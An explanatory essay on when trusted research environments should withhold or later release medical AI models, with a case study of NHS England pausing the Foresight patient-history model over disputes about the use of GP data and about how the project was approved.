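Many models that seem to need permanent withholding can eventually be released. For example, a useful model of a rare drug reaction may be unsafe to release when only six patients have had the reaction, but safe once 600 have. Even NIH's ban on sharing generative genomic models is officially temporary.

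A TRE may also have to withhold a model because of a promise it made to patients. If it told them that only statistics about large groups would ever leave the environment, releasing a model would break that promise even if the model revealed nothing about anyone. The TRE could write to 5,000 volunteers to ask for permission, but it would struggle to ask everyone in a national dataset. It should therefore be careful about making permanent promises in patient leaflets.

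A complete ban is easy for patients to understand, and a persuasive applicant can't talk staff out of it. Those are good reasons for a small TRE to adopt one if nobody there knows how to test a model. But a three-year ban would have much the same advantages, and staff would have to reconsider it when it expired.

### When to look at a refusal again

A refusal to release a model should state what would justify reconsidering it. For a medical model, the age of the data is usually a poor reason. The UK keeps census returns closed for 100 years, by which time few of the people in them are alive. A medical model trained on records from 2020 might similarly be safe to release in 2100, but it would be too out of date for doctors to want to use long before then.

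Retraining from scratch produces a new model, which needs its own decision, but fine-tuning the old one may leave in whatever it memorised.

New defences are a better reason for review, but many of them work only during training, so researchers need the original records to use them. Those records may no longer exist, since some rules, such as those of the European Health Data Space, require environments to delete them after a permit expires. After that, nobody can retrain the model on them or use them to test how much it leaks. A refusal meant to be temporary could then become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Before deleting the records, staff should ask whether the researchers want to train a safer version.

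Reviews can also make rules stricter, as when UK LLC stopped accepting incoming models. Hotchkiss and colleagues say recommendations should keep developing because the risks are still changing.

The more often a TRE reviews a refusal, the more likely it is to release an unsafe model by mistake. If each review has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, the chance that the TRE will have released it after ten annual reviews is about 40%. The TRE should therefore reopen a refusal only when something relevant has changed, and the applicant should have to explain what.

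### Foresight and the limits of confinement

Keeping a model in a secure environment does not settle whether anyone should have trained it. In 2025, doctors and NHS England disagreed about this over Foresight, which had never left the environment where researchers built it.

Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as ChatGPT predicts the next word in a text. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a TRE. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the records covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations, from November 2018 to December 2023.

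Some of the records came from GPs, and the health service had collected them only for purposes related to Covid-19. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that a joint committee of the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said nobody had told it that researchers were using this data to train an AI model. In an RCGP statement (2025), the college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". The committee called for a pause and for NHS England to refer itself to the ICO.

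NHS England paused the project. According to its minutes (NHS England, 2025), its data protection office was reviewing the data sharing, and it had already told the researchers they could not start new projects under the same agreement.

#### What confinement solved

Keeping a model in the secure environment deals fairly well with the risk of disclosure. NHS England says that the data and the model always stay in the environment, and that Amazon Web Services and Databricks, which supply the computing power, cannot access either.

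This protection matters because removing names does not make such detailed records anonymous. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO by the campaign group medConfidential, gives the example of a woman who has given birth three or more times. The dates of those births almost certainly match nobody else in the data, so anyone who knew them could find her record and read the rest of her history. Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, told reporters that it is "very hard" to be completely certain nobody could spot a person in rich health data, according to ZME Science.

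#### What confinement left open

The GPs objected to the purpose of the work and the lack of permission, and a locked environment doesn't address either objection. The Independent reported that Foresight was restricted to research related to Covid-19. But it quoted Dr Tomlinson, a researcher on the project, as saying the team was testing how well the model predicted hospitalisation, death and the onset of over 1,000 conditions.

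Supporters could defend this as a test of a pandemic model, since Covid-19 affects people with many different illnesses. Critics could call Foresight a general medical model that used pandemic data because it was available. NHS England lists uses beyond Covid-19 research among the team's future aims, which suggests that it considered the existing work to be Covid-19 research.

It's hard to say where that limit lies. On 12 June 2025, NHS England's advisory panel considered eight other projects under the same agreement and supported four of them. (medConfidential says the panel rejected most of them, but the minutes show an even split.) The panel supported a study of how the pandemic had affected stroke and dementia, which included work on risk prediction models. It opposed a study of hospital use in the last year of life because the purpose was too broad. By that standard, the panel could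 probably have either supported or opposed Foresight.

People also disagree about who approved the project. A group representing GPs discussed the wider research programme in 2020 and 2021. According to the campaign group medConfidential, Foresight began only in 2023, and the published minutes do not show that the GP group ever considered it. In its complaint, medConfidential also alleges that Health Data Research UK, the charity that arranged the researchers' access, approved projects through its own board instead of NHS England's usual process. NHS England says the project went through a rigorous approval process that involved members of the public.

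If the agreement did not cover the GP data, a promise never to release Foresight would not solve the problem, because researchers could still use the model inside the secure environment. NHS England would have to get permission, ask the researchers to retrain the model without the GP records, or delete it.

If the use was proper, the researchers could continue, but someone would have to decide separately whether a copy of the model could ever leave the secure environment. Membership inference would reveal little, since most people in England are in the data. Staff would do better to test whether someone who knew a few events, such as the dates of three births, could get the rest of a patient's history from the model. The researchers also hope to add clinicians' notes, which would make release harder to justify because language models trained on notes tend to repeat them.

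#### Where the project stands

NHS England's page about Foresight, last edited in July 2025, describes the project as "currently paused", and a copy from July 2026 has the same notice. The page doesn't give the result of the review or a date for restarting. The regulator, the ICO, has not made much public either. Its *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that it withheld part of the information when asked for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight.

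A pause of more than a year affects patients much as a ban would, but NHS England doesn't have to justify it as a ban. Publishing the review would at least show whether the problem was the use of GP data, how the project was approved, or both. It would then be clear whether the researchers could fix the problem by retraining the model.
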